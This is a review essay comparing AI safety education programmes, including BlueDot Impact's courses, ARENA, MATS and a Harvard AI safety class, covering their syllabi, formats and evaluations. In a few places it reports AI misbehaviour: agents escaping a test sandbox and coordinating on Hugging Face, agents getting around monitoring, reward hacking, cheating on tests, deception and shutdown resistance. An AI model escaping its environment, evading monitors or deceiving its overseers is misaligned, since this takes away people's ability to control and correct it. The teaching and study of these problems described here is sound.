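The September 2026 version of BlueDot Impact's course begins with the race to build AGI and why competitors find it hard to cooperate. Participants then look at what drives AI progress and whether it could accelerate. The third unit covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. In the fourth, participants compare strategies, including slowing development, and write their own assessment of the situation. The last unit is about making a plan.

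BlueDot Impact's course omits much of what other people call AI governance. BlueDot Impact (2026) tells applicants to look elsewhere if they want to study biased hiring software or fairness measures, or need help complying with the EU's AI Act. This follows the narrow definition of AI safety in the dispute that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. The choice is defensible for a short course, but a graduate could know a great deal about hypothetical treaties without knowing anything about the law that already applies to their employer.

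BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* goes further, with 40 hours over six units. In April 2026 BlueDot required applicants to have taken *AGI Strategy* or something similar. It rejected about three quarters of applicants, mostly because it thought they had picked the wrong course. By November it no longer required a previous course or a technical background.

The first unit teaches people to read AI companies' claims critically. Its main case is an incident in June and July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment of a hacking test and ended up coordinating on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, participants read an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They look for the evidence that the agents coordinated, what METR left unresolved, and what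 a government would still need to know. They then read the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published two months later. They read it as if they had to brief an important person the next day, noting where the language is vague and what OpenAI does not discuss.

The middle units cover who holds power over AI development, competing proposals for governing it, and what happens to those proposals if progress accelerates. According to BlueDot Impact's outline, Unit 5 covers disputed questions, such as who, if anyone, should slow AI development. Three of its five topics, including international governance, were still unfinished in June 2026.

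One finished topic is open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who can download them can run the model or remove its safeguards. BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* assigns nearly three hours of reading. A paper by Kapoor and colleagues sets out how to judge the risk an open model adds to what people could already do without it. In another, Greenblatt argues that releasing weights becomes too dangerous under certain conditions. Participants then write a page explaining their position and the strongest argument against it.

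The course ends with BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, a long writing exercise about the participant's own future. Participants list their skills and contacts, decide how they would spend a $1 million grant, and choose something to do within 30 days. They then ask others to criticize the plan.

This course teaches technical researchers how outsiders use technical work, though it covers little law. Someone who writes evaluations sees how a civil servant might read the results, and which missing details would make them useless for a decision. Someone who works on training methods learns why those methods matter to governments. For example, some proposals for controlling AI depend on tracking large collections of chips, and become weaker if developers can train a model on many scattered computers.

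In *AI Governance in Higher Education*, Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) propose a semester-long university curriculum that would cover far more law, including European and Chinese rules. They complain that universities split the subject up, teaching engineers to build AI, social scientists to assess it and lawyers to govern it, with little contact between them. They want to teach ethics inside technical courses, with case studies and projects, and to involve people affected by AI systems.

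The curriculum begins with the technical foundations, from hand-written rules to modern language models. It then sorts AI failures into five types: flawed data, wrong goals, bad behaviour in conditions the system did not meet in training, misuse by people, and breakdowns in oversight, such as when an AI agent gets around monitoring. A machine learning researcher could skip most of the first part but might find the list of failures a good introduction to the subject, because it starts with problems engineers already recognise and ends with ones that only institutions can solve.

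It is still a proposal, which Weuts and colleagues support with reviews of other people's teaching. They acknowledge that the field lacks strong evidence about which methods work.

### How much has changed since 2023

Comparing three versions of BlueDot's technical course side by side shows most clearly how fast the teaching changes. The 2023 list combines BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* with a participant's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. The middle column comes from BlueDot Impact and dates from June 2024 or later.

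| Unit | Early 2023 | From mid-2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | AI and the years ahead | The technical challenge with AI |
| 2 | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | What is AI alignment? | Training safer models |
| 3 | Goal misgeneralisation | Learning from human or AI feedback | Detecting danger |
| 4 | Task decomposition for scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Understanding AI |
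| 5 | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight | Robustness, unlearning and control | Minimising harm |
| 6 | Interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Start contributing |
| 7 | Governance, or agent foundations | Technical governance approaches | |
| 8 | | Contributing to AI safety | |

Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot check unaided, took up two of the seven weeks in 2023. In 2026 it has one core reading and a list of optional ones. Evaluations and control, neither of which had its own week in 2023, now together fill a large part of two units.

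The readings have changed even more than the headings. Two units from the middle version, BlueDot Impact's *Mechanistic interpretability* and *What is AI alignment?*, list eleven core readings between them. Only two of these, an introduction to each subject, are still core in 2026. Two more are now optional, and the other seven are gone.

Governance readings have shifted from essays to records of events. Participants in an early BlueDot Impact unit, *Challenges in achieving AI safety*, read pieces such as *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, while later participants read an investigation by METR. Until about the middle of 2026, BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* course included the unit *Defence in Depth*, which covered successive layers of protection, from treaties to prevent dangerous training to helping society withstand attacks. By September, a unit on strategies had replaced it.

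These changes to the syllabus are mostly good. In 2021 a course had to rely on arguments that models might one day cheat or deceive, and now it can assign experiments in which they do. But the changes also make the courses harder to evaluate, because a study of people who took one in 2023 or 2024 evaluates a syllabus that BlueDot no longer teaches.

### Whether to teach agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents. A typical question is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. In early 2023, students could choose this topic instead of governance in week 7, with about 100 minutes of material. The topic was gone by mid-2024, and no reading in BlueDot's 2026 technical course is devoted to it.

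There were good reasons to drop the subject. It requires a lot of mathematics, and most newcomers would not use a week's material on it so early on. The research is also slow, so if AGI arrives within a few years, theorists may not finish in time to help. A course that wants people to contribute soon should teach methods they can try on today's models.

The argument for keeping agent foundations in the course concerns future systems much more intelligent than people. Researchers have tested most of the course's methods on current models, but nobody knows whether they would work on such systems. Google DeepMind's plan, the core reading in Unit 2, leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Supporters of agent foundations think that a solution will need strong theory, and that too few people will work on the theory if newcomers no longer hear about it.

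People who already know they are interested can still find material. *Self-study* lists a guide to agent foundations and a mathematics-heavy reading list by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy on a related approach, but these are little help to someone who has never heard of the subject. BlueDot was probably right to drop the week. Still, one optional article would add almost nothing to the workload, and it would let the few participants with the right mathematical background find out that the work exists.

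### Starting with models or with catastrophes

The Center for AI Safety's textbook opens with catastrophes and then explains AI, whereas Weuts and colleagues explain AI first. MAIA begins with machine learning and forecasts, then spends two weeks on alignment failures before reaching bioterrorism and power-seeking. BlueDot's technical course starts with failures that researchers have already observed and makes the classic AI takeover scenarios optional.

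Starting a course with the catastrophes AI might cause gives people a reason to learn the rest. It also helps them judge whether a technique addresses the danger, whereas people who learn the technique first may never ask what it is for. Removing virology from the training data, for example, might stop a terrorist from getting the model's help with a pathogen, but it would do little about a model that seeks power and can get it by other means.

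Introductory material that starts with observed failures puts the best evidence first. These include reward hacking, which machine learning researchers can check against their own experience. A story about AI taking over the world has many steps, and a reader who rejects one of them may dismiss everything that follows.

No one seems to have tested the two orders against each other. The low ratings for "What is AI alignment?" in 2024 could be due to starting with general arguments, in readings such as *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, or equally to the session's objectives, which BlueDot thought were unclear.

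Starting with observed failures seems better for machine learning researchers, provided that somebody then makes the case that such failures could lead to catastrophe. A model that cheats on a programming test is a nuisance, but sceptics dispute whether the same tendency could become disastrous in a more capable model. BlueDot covers part of this argument in the core reading *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, but makes *What failure looks like* and *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* optional. Jones found that an optional text rarely had more than 20 readers among the participants. BlueDot strongly recommends taking *AGI Strategy* first, which should help, but someone who goes straight to the technical course could miss the fullest version of the argument.

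### Sceptics on the reading list

BlueDot assigns more criticism of the field than one might expect from an organisation that recruits people into it. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is one of only four core items in the introduction to interpretability. The optional readings include *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* and *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. In the unit on evaluations, *We need a Science of Evals* is a core item, and an optional article questions whether companies' tests for biological risk measure the right thing.

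Almost all of this is criticism of safety methods by people who want better ones. If interpretability can't find a deceptive model, the danger is greater than participants thought. The paper on shutdown resistance is an exception, because it offers an innocent explanation for an alarming result. Judging by their titles, none of the ten core and optional readings in Unit 1 argues that AGI is far away or that advanced AI would be easy to control.

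The governance courses do better at presenting opposing views. *AGI Strategy* now has a part called "Examining the objections", although it comes in the fourth of five units, after three on the race, the pace of progress and the threats. An earlier version of the unit on threats, BlueDot Impact's *Pathways to Harm*, included an article on how real the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism is. *Frontier AI Governance* includes readings from both sides of the debate over open weights, and BlueDot Impact also lists an exercise called "Argue it out (with yourself)".

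The Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a Harvard course organised around three communities with different views of AI, including the accelerationists, who expect AI to bring enormous benefits.

There is a case for leaving sceptics out of these courses. Time is short, and participants have already met plenty of scepticism in the news and at work. AI has also improved so quickly that many articles about what it would never do have been proved wrong. Assigning a weak critique is worse than assigning none, because participants refute it easily and think they have dealt with the objection.

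I find the case for including them stronger, at least for courses that hope to reach AI researchers.

Researchers and their colleagues will raise objections, and a graduate who has never read the best argument against the course's premise will struggle to answer it. Participants may also disagree too little. When BlueDot had people vote on statements about AI in March 2024, Jones reports, they agreed so much that staff had to try out more controversial statements. Selection may explain some of that agreement, but a one-sided reading list would not encourage more disagreement.

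Unit 1 could easily fix this by including one good article arguing that catastrophe is unlikely, along with the best reply to it. Some participants already seek out this debate. One student on the Center for AI Safety's course earned an honourable mention for a project on whether AI systems reason at all or merely imitate people who do.

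## How the teaching is done: discussion, programming and supervised research

Anyone can read BlueDot's curriculum for free, so people who apply for a course mostly want help getting through it. Some programmes have participants discuss the readings, while others have them write code or do supervised research. Discussion is the cheapest method and reaches the most people. Much of what organisers know about running discussions dates from the summer of 2021, when the Cambridge organisers first tried them with strangers.

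### The summer 2021 round

For seven weeks from mid-July, participants read for about two hours a week and then met online for an hour and a half, in groups of about five with a facilitator. Ngo gave an opening talk on machine learning for those who knew little about it. After the seven weeks, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own.

The organisers wanted each group to contain people who knew roughly the same amount. They ranked everyone by knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, and divided the ranking into batches of 15 people and three facilitators. The members of each batch entered the hours they were free in an online form, and a program looked for three meeting times that would split the batch into three groups. The form worked badly outside Britain. People in India could choose from one hour a day, and people in California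 could not tell which day they were filling in.

Few of the 28 facilitators were experts. The organisers classed 11 as computer science undergraduates, 13 as people with machine learning skills but no doctorate, three as having a doctorate in the subject and one as a machine learning professional. The 15 who answered a survey had read, on average, 68% of the core readings before the course began, so they were reading about a third of the material for the first time along with their groups. That is acceptable if they only have to keep a discussion going, but it is a problem when all five participants have misunderstood the same paper.

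The organisers admitted 168 of roughly 260 applicants. Around 120 of the 168 (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions. By mid-November, 83 people, about half of those admitted, had returned the feedback form.

The attendance figure is probably rough, because the organisers relied on facilitators to report who had turned up. They later said that most facilitators in the 2022 round, which used the same method, ignored the attendance form. The feedback ratings come mainly from people who liked the course enough to stay, since those who stop attending seldom fill in the survey. There was also no comparison group.

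| What participants rated | Average out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending the course | 8.5 |
| Their facilitator | 8.4 |
| Discussions | 7.8 |
| Talks by researchers | 7.8 |
| Readings | 7.5 |
| Project | 6.6 |
| Exercises | 5.7 |

### What participants valued

Many participants said the weekly meeting made them do the reading. One thought they would otherwise have spent another year or two dipping into technical papers, choosing them less well and absorbing less. Another had been meaning to read much of the material for several years. Most respondents judged the course two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. These estimates can't be verified, but they suggest that respondents considered the course a worthwhile use of their summer.

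Participants also valued discussing the risks with people who treated them as a serious subject and not as science fiction. Several said this made the concern feel more real to them. The organisers counted this as a benefit, but I think it is a mixed one, because meeting four sensible people who worry about something makes the worry seem more reasonable, whether or not the arguments for it are good.

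By the end, 42% of respondents were more concerned about AI risk than before, 49% had not changed their minds, 5% were less concerned and 4% were unsure. Those who were more concerned mentioned the number of ways things could go wrong and how few people were working on them. The survey can't separate the effect of the readings from the effect of the group.

About 83% of respondents were comfortable contributing, 11% only partly and 2% not at all. Some of the hesitant respondents felt more junior than the rest of their group, which the matching should have prevented, and others struggled with English.

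### What went wrong

The exercises did worst. They were mostly long questions to think about during or after the reading, and facilitators rarely asked about the answers, so participants stopped doing them. A minority found them very helpful, so the questions themselves may have been fine.

The projects suffered from late planning. The organisers did not explain them properly until about week six, and a talk on how research leads to practical change came near the end of the project period, too late to influence what people chose to do. Many participants wanted more time, a collaborator or some expert advice. One would have been happy with a 15-minute chat about whether the idea was any good. The low rating is a little unfair, though, because most of the bad scores came from people who had not finished a project.

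Some discussion groups lost almost all their members while others thrived. When two or three people in a group of five stop coming, the discussion gets much worse, which gives the rest a good reason to leave too. The organisers blamed poor matching, uneven facilitation and the difficulty of rescheduling across time zones.

The most worrying result is that participants, when asked what still confused them, often named inner and outer alignment, which were central ideas in the course, and several of the main proposals for supervising powerful systems. Some confusion is healthy, since researchers argue about these ideas too. But the organisers did not test what participants had understood, though they listed such a test as a possible improvement for later rounds.

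### What the organisers changed

The organisers started with the facilitators. In 2021 they had offered them a one-hour workshop to practise handling a difficult discussion. For the round that began in January 2022, they also offered each facilitator £800. In a group of five, this comes to £160 per participant, more than a third of the £440 that each place cost that year. The organisers still struggled to find enough facilitators and ended up messaging acquaintances at the last minute.

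BlueDot later hired teaching fellows, who had to lead a mock discussion as part of their application. Fellows worked at least half-time and led five to ten courses each, which gives facilitators far more practice than a volunteer gets from one group a year.

BlueDot also began recording attendance by having participants log in to each session through its website. It breaks up groups with low attendance and moves the remaining members to more active ones. Participants who are busy one evening can join another group that week without asking anyone. These changes should improve discussions, but they also mean that attendance in recent rounds can't be compared with 2021, when someone who missed a session had to message the organiser.

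Software took over much of the routine work. In 2022, two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one person then spent three months running the course. By 2024, running a course took about a fifth of one person's time.

The exercises changed most. By 2024 participants had to complete them before the meeting, because the meeting depended on them. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) sets out each session almost to the minute. The second session, on what AI safety is, lasts an hour and 50 minutes and begins with 15 minutes on questions from the reading. Participants then take five minutes to vote by instinct on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". They spend ten minutes in pairs working out why they voted differently, and 15 minutes discussing it as a group.

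The exercises come after a break. Each participant has researched a case in which an AI system did something its developers did not want. Participants pair up, and each spends seven minutes teaching the other about their case without looking at their notes. Some of them then have to explain the case they have just heard about to the full group. They describe what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and whether the fault lay in the goal its developers set or in the goal it learned.

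The ban on notes is based on the testing effect, psychologists' finding that people tend to remember more of what they have had to recall than of what they have only reread. The advantage usually appears after days rather than minutes, so a good explanation at the end of the session is weak evidence that the method worked. To find out, BlueDot would have to ask for the explanation again a week or two later.

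When a group of eight splits into pairs, four people can talk at once instead of one. Pairs also let shy participants try out an opinion on one person first. The organiser of an eight-week course using BlueDot's materials in Christchurch, New Zealand, found that students stayed within their existing friendship groups and were reluctant to share views they were unsure of.

Some activities are closer to a game. In the first session of 2024, participants were told that within 24 hours a secretive company would release an AI able to do many remote jobs, and that nobody else knew. They had to agree on a plan. Halfway through, the facilitator revealed that North Korea had stolen the model and was making threats. This is a good way to get people thinking about who could stop a release, but it is less good at teaching them how likely such events are, because the scenario assumes they happen.

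### One facilitator's session

In August 2026, Chris Strahle, a medical doctor who leads groups at BlueDot Impact, published an account of what a facilitator does before, during and after a session. Strahle mainly teaches biosecurity, but the discussions follow the same format as those on AI.

Two days before a session, Strahle reminds participants to do the reading. If the exercise offers a choice of cases, Strahle asks everyone to say which one they have picked, because a session is dull when six people have prepared the same case. Strahle then writes out answers to the exercises to compare with the participants' answers.

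Strahle joins the call five minutes early to chat and deal with technical problems. Participants keep their cameras on. They also leave their microphones on unless there is an echo, because people respond faster when they don't have to unmute themselves. People who want to speak raise a virtual hand, and Strahle calls on them roughly in order but sometimes lets a quiet person go first.

Long speeches are a common problem in discussion groups, so Strahle limits them with a rule that everyone hears in the first session. When someone has spoken for a minute or two, Strahle raises a hand, and the speaker then has two more sentences or 30 seconds, whichever is shorter. If that fails, Strahle sums up the point and calls on someone else. When the group splits into pairs, Strahle briefly checks that each pair has started, then spends longer with the interesting conversations. At the end, participants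 divide up the next week's cases.

Strahle asks participants who come unprepared to leave and join another group later in the week, and to explain what kept them from preparing in case BlueDot can help. Unprepared participants could previously stay and listen, but they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared the next time.

This probably improves the discussion for everyone else. It also makes the course harder for people with young children or unpredictable jobs. A researcher with a paper deadline might well give up after being sent away once. BlueDot has not published a comparison of strict and lenient groups, so Strahle's experience is the main evidence for the rule.

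I have more doubts about the prepared answers. Strahle puts the word "correct" in quotation marks, presumably because many of the questions have no agreed answer. A prepared answer is useful for judging whether someone has understood how a safety method works. But a facilitator with a polished answer about whether that method will be enough could easily steer the group towards it, especially a group that already tends to agree.

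### Shorter, more intensive courses

Participants drop out of weekly courses along the way, and one solution is to fit the course into a few days. BlueDot Impact's *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* took three hours a day for five days, online and in small groups. The total of 15 hours is less than two thirds of the time planned for readings and discussions in the summer 2021 course.

Meeting in person allows longer days. BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* describes five days in its office with seven participants, who studied particular threats and developed plans to counter them. The aim was to produce at least one pair of co-founders ready to start something. By Friday the group had written six documents, on subjects including data centre security and simulated crises, but BlueDot was still unsure whether it had produced such a pair.

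According to BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, 24 people spent four days at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California, from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Some were exploring AI safety and others already worked in the field. BlueDot Impact said elsewhere that the aim was to help people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute.

Participants read original sources on AI's capabilities and risks and discussed them in small groups. They described futures they would like to see, compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI, and talked about the organisations working on it. Each participant also drafted a career memo covering options, open questions and possible next steps, and got comments from others. Facilitators and people working in the field were available for private conversations.

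I would most like other courses to copy the debates. The organisers assigned the positions, so participants might have to argue for something they did not believe. This meant someone had to make the best case for the other side, which nobody has to do in an ordinary discussion among people who mostly agree.

BlueDot calls the week an experiment and says it has ended. People can still fill in the application form to express interest, but BlueDot warns that they may not hear back, which suggests that it has no firm plan to repeat the week. Its description of the programme includes no ratings or outcomes. Good ratings would have been weak evidence that the week worked, since people generally enjoy four days of conversation with like-minded strangers. Knowing how many of the 24 were following their memos six months later would be more useful, but six months have not yet passed.

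A residential course can also be designed around a profession. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day course that ML4Good and the company EquiStamp ran in September in East Sussex, England, for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions. The course followed an AI system from training through testing to safeguards, and linked each stage to a decision the participants make at work, such as whether to believe a supplier's safety claims. Most participants had little or no previous contact with AI safety events. They would have struggled with an application form that asked for evidence of commitment to the field, but they already had jobs in which they could use what they learned.

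### Learning by programming

The organiser in Christchurch added a session to BlueDot's syllabus, a video in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy builds a small language model from scratch. Some students thought it was the most valuable session of all, which is not surprising because most of the class was studying computer science. Discussion can teach people what interpretability is for, but they need to write some code before they can do it themselves.

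The best-known programming course in the field is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which meets full-time in London. Its round from 25 May to 26 June 2026 had 26 participants. On most days in the early weeks, participants do a short reading and then work in pairs at one computer on structured exercises. Later, in the chapter on interpretability, they finish the core exercises and then choose others from a long list, and in the last week they choose a research paper to work on.

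*How ARENA course material gets made* explains that the exercises often begin with the writer reproducing a published result, then turning that work into exercises. It suggests, for instance, reusing any diagrams the writer drew or pictured while working out the result. The topic should normally be one that researchers are still studying, except in the chapters that teach basic skills.

ARENA has recently added eight sets of exercises. Three are on interpretability, and the other five, which take one day each, make up a new chapter on alignment science. ARENA recommends that people first build a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, but after that they can start with almost any of the new sets.

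One of the new sets covers linear probes, the small programs that look for a signal inside a model. Probes are easiest to understand through Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on written records of the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without ever seeing a board. The question is whether it nevertheless keeps track of where the pieces are. A programmer can find out in five steps:

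1. Run many games through the model and save its internal activity after each move. This activity is a long list of numbers.
2. Train a probe for each of the 64 squares. The probe multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds up the results, which gives one score each for "empty", "mine" and "theirs". Training adjusts the weights until the highest score usually matches the real board.
3. Test the probe on games it has not seen. If it still gets the squares right, the information is present in the model.
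4. Alter the internal activity so that the probe reads one of the opponent's pieces as the player's own.
5. Check the model's next prediction. If it now favours moves that would be legal on the altered board, the model was using the information, and the probe had not simply found a coincidence.

Someone who has only read about probes may well stop at the third step and conclude that the model "knows" the board. Doing the fourth and fifth steps teaches students to ask whether a signal affects what the model does. The same question arises when a company claims its probe can detect deception.

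The exercises are hard to do alone. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports on a part-time programme that teaches ARENA's material on Saturdays. Participants studied for another three hours and 25 minutes a week, on average, and found the week on Othello-GPT hardest. On average, they estimated that they would have had a 41.8% chance of finishing the curriculum on their own, and nine of the 19 who answered put it at 30% or less.

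These guesses are plausible, though they come from people who had just finished the programme and had every reason to think it had helped. A bug that an instructor can spot in two minutes can take a beginner an entire evening, and few people will spend many evenings in a row that way. A partner also helps, and makes it more awkward to have an AI model write the answer, which would complete the exercise without teaching the beginner anything.

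Local groups have found cheap ways to provide this support. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* runs from nine to five on 14 Saturdays between November 2026 and March 2027, with an instructor and up to 12 participants. Participants can start in any week, and each works only on the sections they need. The course is free, including lunch, but requires a refundable $300 deposit. The deposit discourages people who are not serious, but it is also a barrier for anyone who cannot spare $300 for four months.

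ARENA judges each round by whether it attracted good participants, taught them the necessary machine learning skills, introduced them to the AI safety community and sped up their move into the field. Its summaries first report how much participants enjoyed the program. The average rating was 8.8 out of 10 in the May and June round, down from 9.7 among the 29 participants in the January and February round. With groups this small, a few unhappy people could account for most of the drop. Enjoyment is also a poor measure of a programming course, because participants may learn the most on a frustrating day.

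### Research projects

Research differs from even open-ended exercises because nobody has worked out the answers yet. A short project is the easiest way for students to find out whether they like doing it.

The Technical AI Safety Project Sprint at BlueDot Impact lasts five weeks. In January 2026 one participant, Ivan Wiryadi, tested whether probes that other researchers had trained to recognise high-stakes conversations would work in a language not included in their training. Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian and ran the probes on them without retraining the probes.

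Each probe was judged by the chance that it would score a high-stakes conversation higher than an ordinary one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 a perfect result. Changing the language lowered the average only slightly, from 0.905 to 0.896 on one model and from 0.897 to 0.887 on another. Performance fell much more, by between 6% and 13%, when the probes moved from the artificial conversations used in training to realistic ones. Wiryadi concluded that this was the more urgent problem for anyone who wanted to use them.

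Wiryadi's project was a sensible one for five weeks because the probes and test data already existed, the question was narrow, and either answer would have been worth knowing. Beginners tend to choose something much larger. BlueDot named it one of the outstanding submissions, so it shows what a participant can do in that time but isn't typical.

Such projects need some money for computing. By April 2026 BlueDot had made 77 small grants totalling a little over $50,000, or about $650 each, mostly for computing time and access to commercial models. A few hundred dollars is often enough to test a published claim on a second model.

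### Working under a mentor

Participants in 2021 lacked someone to tell them early on that their idea was too big or had already been done. A research fellowship provides someone who can do this.

SPAR and MATS both match participants with mentors through the application. SPAR mentors describe their projects before anyone applies. At MATS, which is full-time and in person, people apply to a mentor's stream, and how much of the project is fixed in advance varies by mentor.

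According to MATS, fellows in the stream led by BlueDot's Dewi Erwan spend the first week or two deciding what to do, with Erwan's help, and the rest of the programme doing it. Those who want to found a company begin by imagining how AI development might go and which threats would follow. They pick one threat, look for the most promising ways to reduce it, and choose the approach that best fits their skills. By the end they should have a first strategy that is good enough to recruit a team and raise money. Research fellows are more often expected to produce a paper or a written report.

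A project the mentor has defined is safer for a beginner, because the mentor has presumably checked that it can be done in the time available. The fellow learns to carry out research but gets less practice in choosing a question, which many researchers consider the harder skill. With an open project, the fellow gets that practice but may lose a month to a bad choice. Erwan promises regular feedback and introductions, which should reduce that risk.

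There is little evidence on how much difference full-time work makes. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* appealed for funds for a part-time online research programme, and a commenter who had taken part in 2021–22 compared it with MATS. They had learned a lot at the camp and gone deeper into AI safety partly because of it, but had got more out of MATS, which they found unsurprising because MATS was full-time and in person. They also defended the camp's format, saying that it costs very little and lets people try research without leaving their jobs. This is one person's experience, and anyone who does two programmes is likely to get more from the second because of the first.

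Most programmes run once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly, according to Larkin's (2026) directory, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*. Many of those starting this winter had closed applications by October. Someone who finishes an introductory course in November may have to wait until spring to apply for anything, and Larkin advises filling in every expression-of-interest form in the meantime.

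### Comparing the formats

The table gives the approximate time each format takes. It assumes eight-hour days for ARENA and for the Saturdays in Montréal.

| Format | Time per participant | Teaching staff | What participants practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly discussion | 25 to 40 hours | One facilitator for 5 to 12 people | Explaining and questioning arguments |
| Context Week | 4 days | Facilitators and visiting practitioners | Debating, planning a career |
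| ARENA material on Saturdays in Montréal | Up to 112 hours | One instructor for up to 12 people | Writing and testing research code |
| ARENA in London | About 200 hours | Instructors, full-time | Writing and testing research code |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | A mentor for each project | Carrying out a research project |
| MATS | Full-time for the whole programme | A mentor for each stream | Choosing and carrying out a project |

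Discussion needs little staff time once the materials exist. In 2021, facilitators spent 2.6 hours a week on their group in addition to the weekly session of an hour and a half. This came to about 29 hours over the seven weeks, or six hours per participant. The organiser in Christchurch, who also had to find the students and adapt the slides, spent about 150 hours on a group of around nine, or 17 hours per participant. That figure should fall if the course runs again.

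Costs are harder to compare because there seem to be no figures calculated on the same basis for all these formats. The £440 per place in 2022 covered an online course with part-time facilitators. A residential course also has to cover beds and meals, and a full-time fellowship usually has to add a stipend, since few people can go months without an income. The scarcest resource in a fellowship is probably the mentor's time. An organiser can train a new facilitator in weeks, but a good research mentor needs years of experience and could be doing research instead.

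Comparing what people learn is harder still, because the programmes mostly report what participants thought of them. A programming course could measure skill quite easily by setting the same task before and after. A discussion course could ask people who had and hadn't taken it to criticise an unfamiliar safety proposal, and have an expert mark the answers without knowing which group each came from. Neither test would cost much compared with running the courses.

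The usual order of discussion, then programming, then research makes little sense for people who already train models professionally. Much of ARENA's early material would bore them, and they hardly need a fellowship to learn what research is like. They would probably gain most from a few discussions with people at their own level, followed by two or three of the days on alignment science, which they could start almost at once. The 2021 organisers were right to group people by what they knew, but with only one machine learning professional among their 28 facilitators, they could not have done this for many experts.

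## University courses for credit

Students can take a course for credit in place of another course, rather than giving up their evenings as they would for a discussion group, so it attracts different people. Someone who needs one more computing course to graduate may choose AI safety because it sounds interesting, without having decided that AI is dangerous. In the official evaluation of CS 2881r, the graduate course Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, Harvard (2025) asked students why they had enrolled. Twenty-two ticked "elective" and 14 said that the course counted towards a requirement (they could tick both).

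One student highly recommended the course to future students, despite describing themselves as not "super crazy about safety" and saying that the course had not entirely changed their research interests. This student might well not have made it past BlueDot's application form.

A university can also require students to have relevant background knowledge. Barak spent the second lecture on how developers train modern language models, including some of the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and moved on to attacks on those models in the third. A professor can also supervise a dissertation or recommend a student to a laboratory, which a volunteer facilitator usually can't. Of the 30 people who rated how well the course pointed them to a possible dissertation topic or research lab, 23 called it excellent.

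Courses for credit require someone to mark the work, and lecturers have few ready-made assignments to choose from. Much of the writing on alignment is also in a form that machine learning students aren't used to. *About This Course* (2024), the introduction to a graduate course on alignment, explains that students would present and discuss papers on subjects with a published literature, such as robustness. The instructor would lecture on the rest, most of which no course of this kind had covered before.

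### Admission by homework

Barak capped enrollment in the Harvard class to keep discussion possible and limit computing costs. Rinberg (2026), the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. About half were experienced undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students, of whom Rinberg guessed that 20% were doing doctorates. That would be only about seven people, so even a graduate course at Harvard taught few researchers in the strict sense.

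Applicants had to complete a "homework zero" by 4 August, a month before the first lecture. Barak announced the task in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. They had to reproduce a version of a result called emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure computer code, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Harvard and MIT students could apply, and Barak offered each applicant up to $40 for computing costs.

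Staff considered each applicant's homework, background and interest in the subject. The homework is a fairer test for sceptics than an essay about motivation, because someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated can still reproduce the result. But it took several hours of a summer holiday, which must have put off many people who were only mildly curious. Some of those admitted were already committed to AI safety. Jay, Natalia and Atticus wrote up the first lecture in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, and one of them helped to run Harvard's AI safety student group.

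### Readings and weekly experiments

Throughout the course, Barak wanted students to ask whether each danger gets better or worse as AI systems grow, and whether each safety method works better or worse. The lectures covered jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), content policies, AI that improves itself, economics, interpretability and military uses. Barak called the course a "tasting menu" in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* and worried that students learned less when the lectures became too philosophical.

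Students did the reading on Perusall, a website where a class annotates a shared copy of a text and replies to each other's comments. Barak read the comments to see what had confused students and to plan later lectures. But staff enforced the reading only lightly, and some students left no substantive comments. One student complained that more than 150 pages of reading makes people start skimming early. Rinberg would enforce the reading a little more next time.

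At nearly every lecture, a group of about four students spent 15 minutes presenting an experiment on the week's topic. The plan that Barak posted for the second week was to find out whether a language model does better on tests if the prompt tells it that it is a particular famous person:

1. Make a list of 10,000 well-known people and give each name a score.
2. Pick a name at random, with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so that names with higher scores come up more often.
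3. Begin the prompt with "You are" and the name, and have the model answer test questions.
4. Raise the name's score if the answers are good, lower it if they are bad, and repeat.

This is a simple policy-gradient method, from the same family developers use to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. The program adjusts only 10,000 scores, not the billions of numbers inside the model, so the project is manageable for four students.

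Barak had doubted that groups could do anything useful in so little time and was pleasantly surprised. Barak also liked hearing about the failures, since researchers usually present only what worked. The experiments took a lot of effort but earned no credit. Rinberg suggests giving extra credit for them or letting them replace the midterm assignment, and telling groups more clearly what staff expect.

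### Reproducing other people's results

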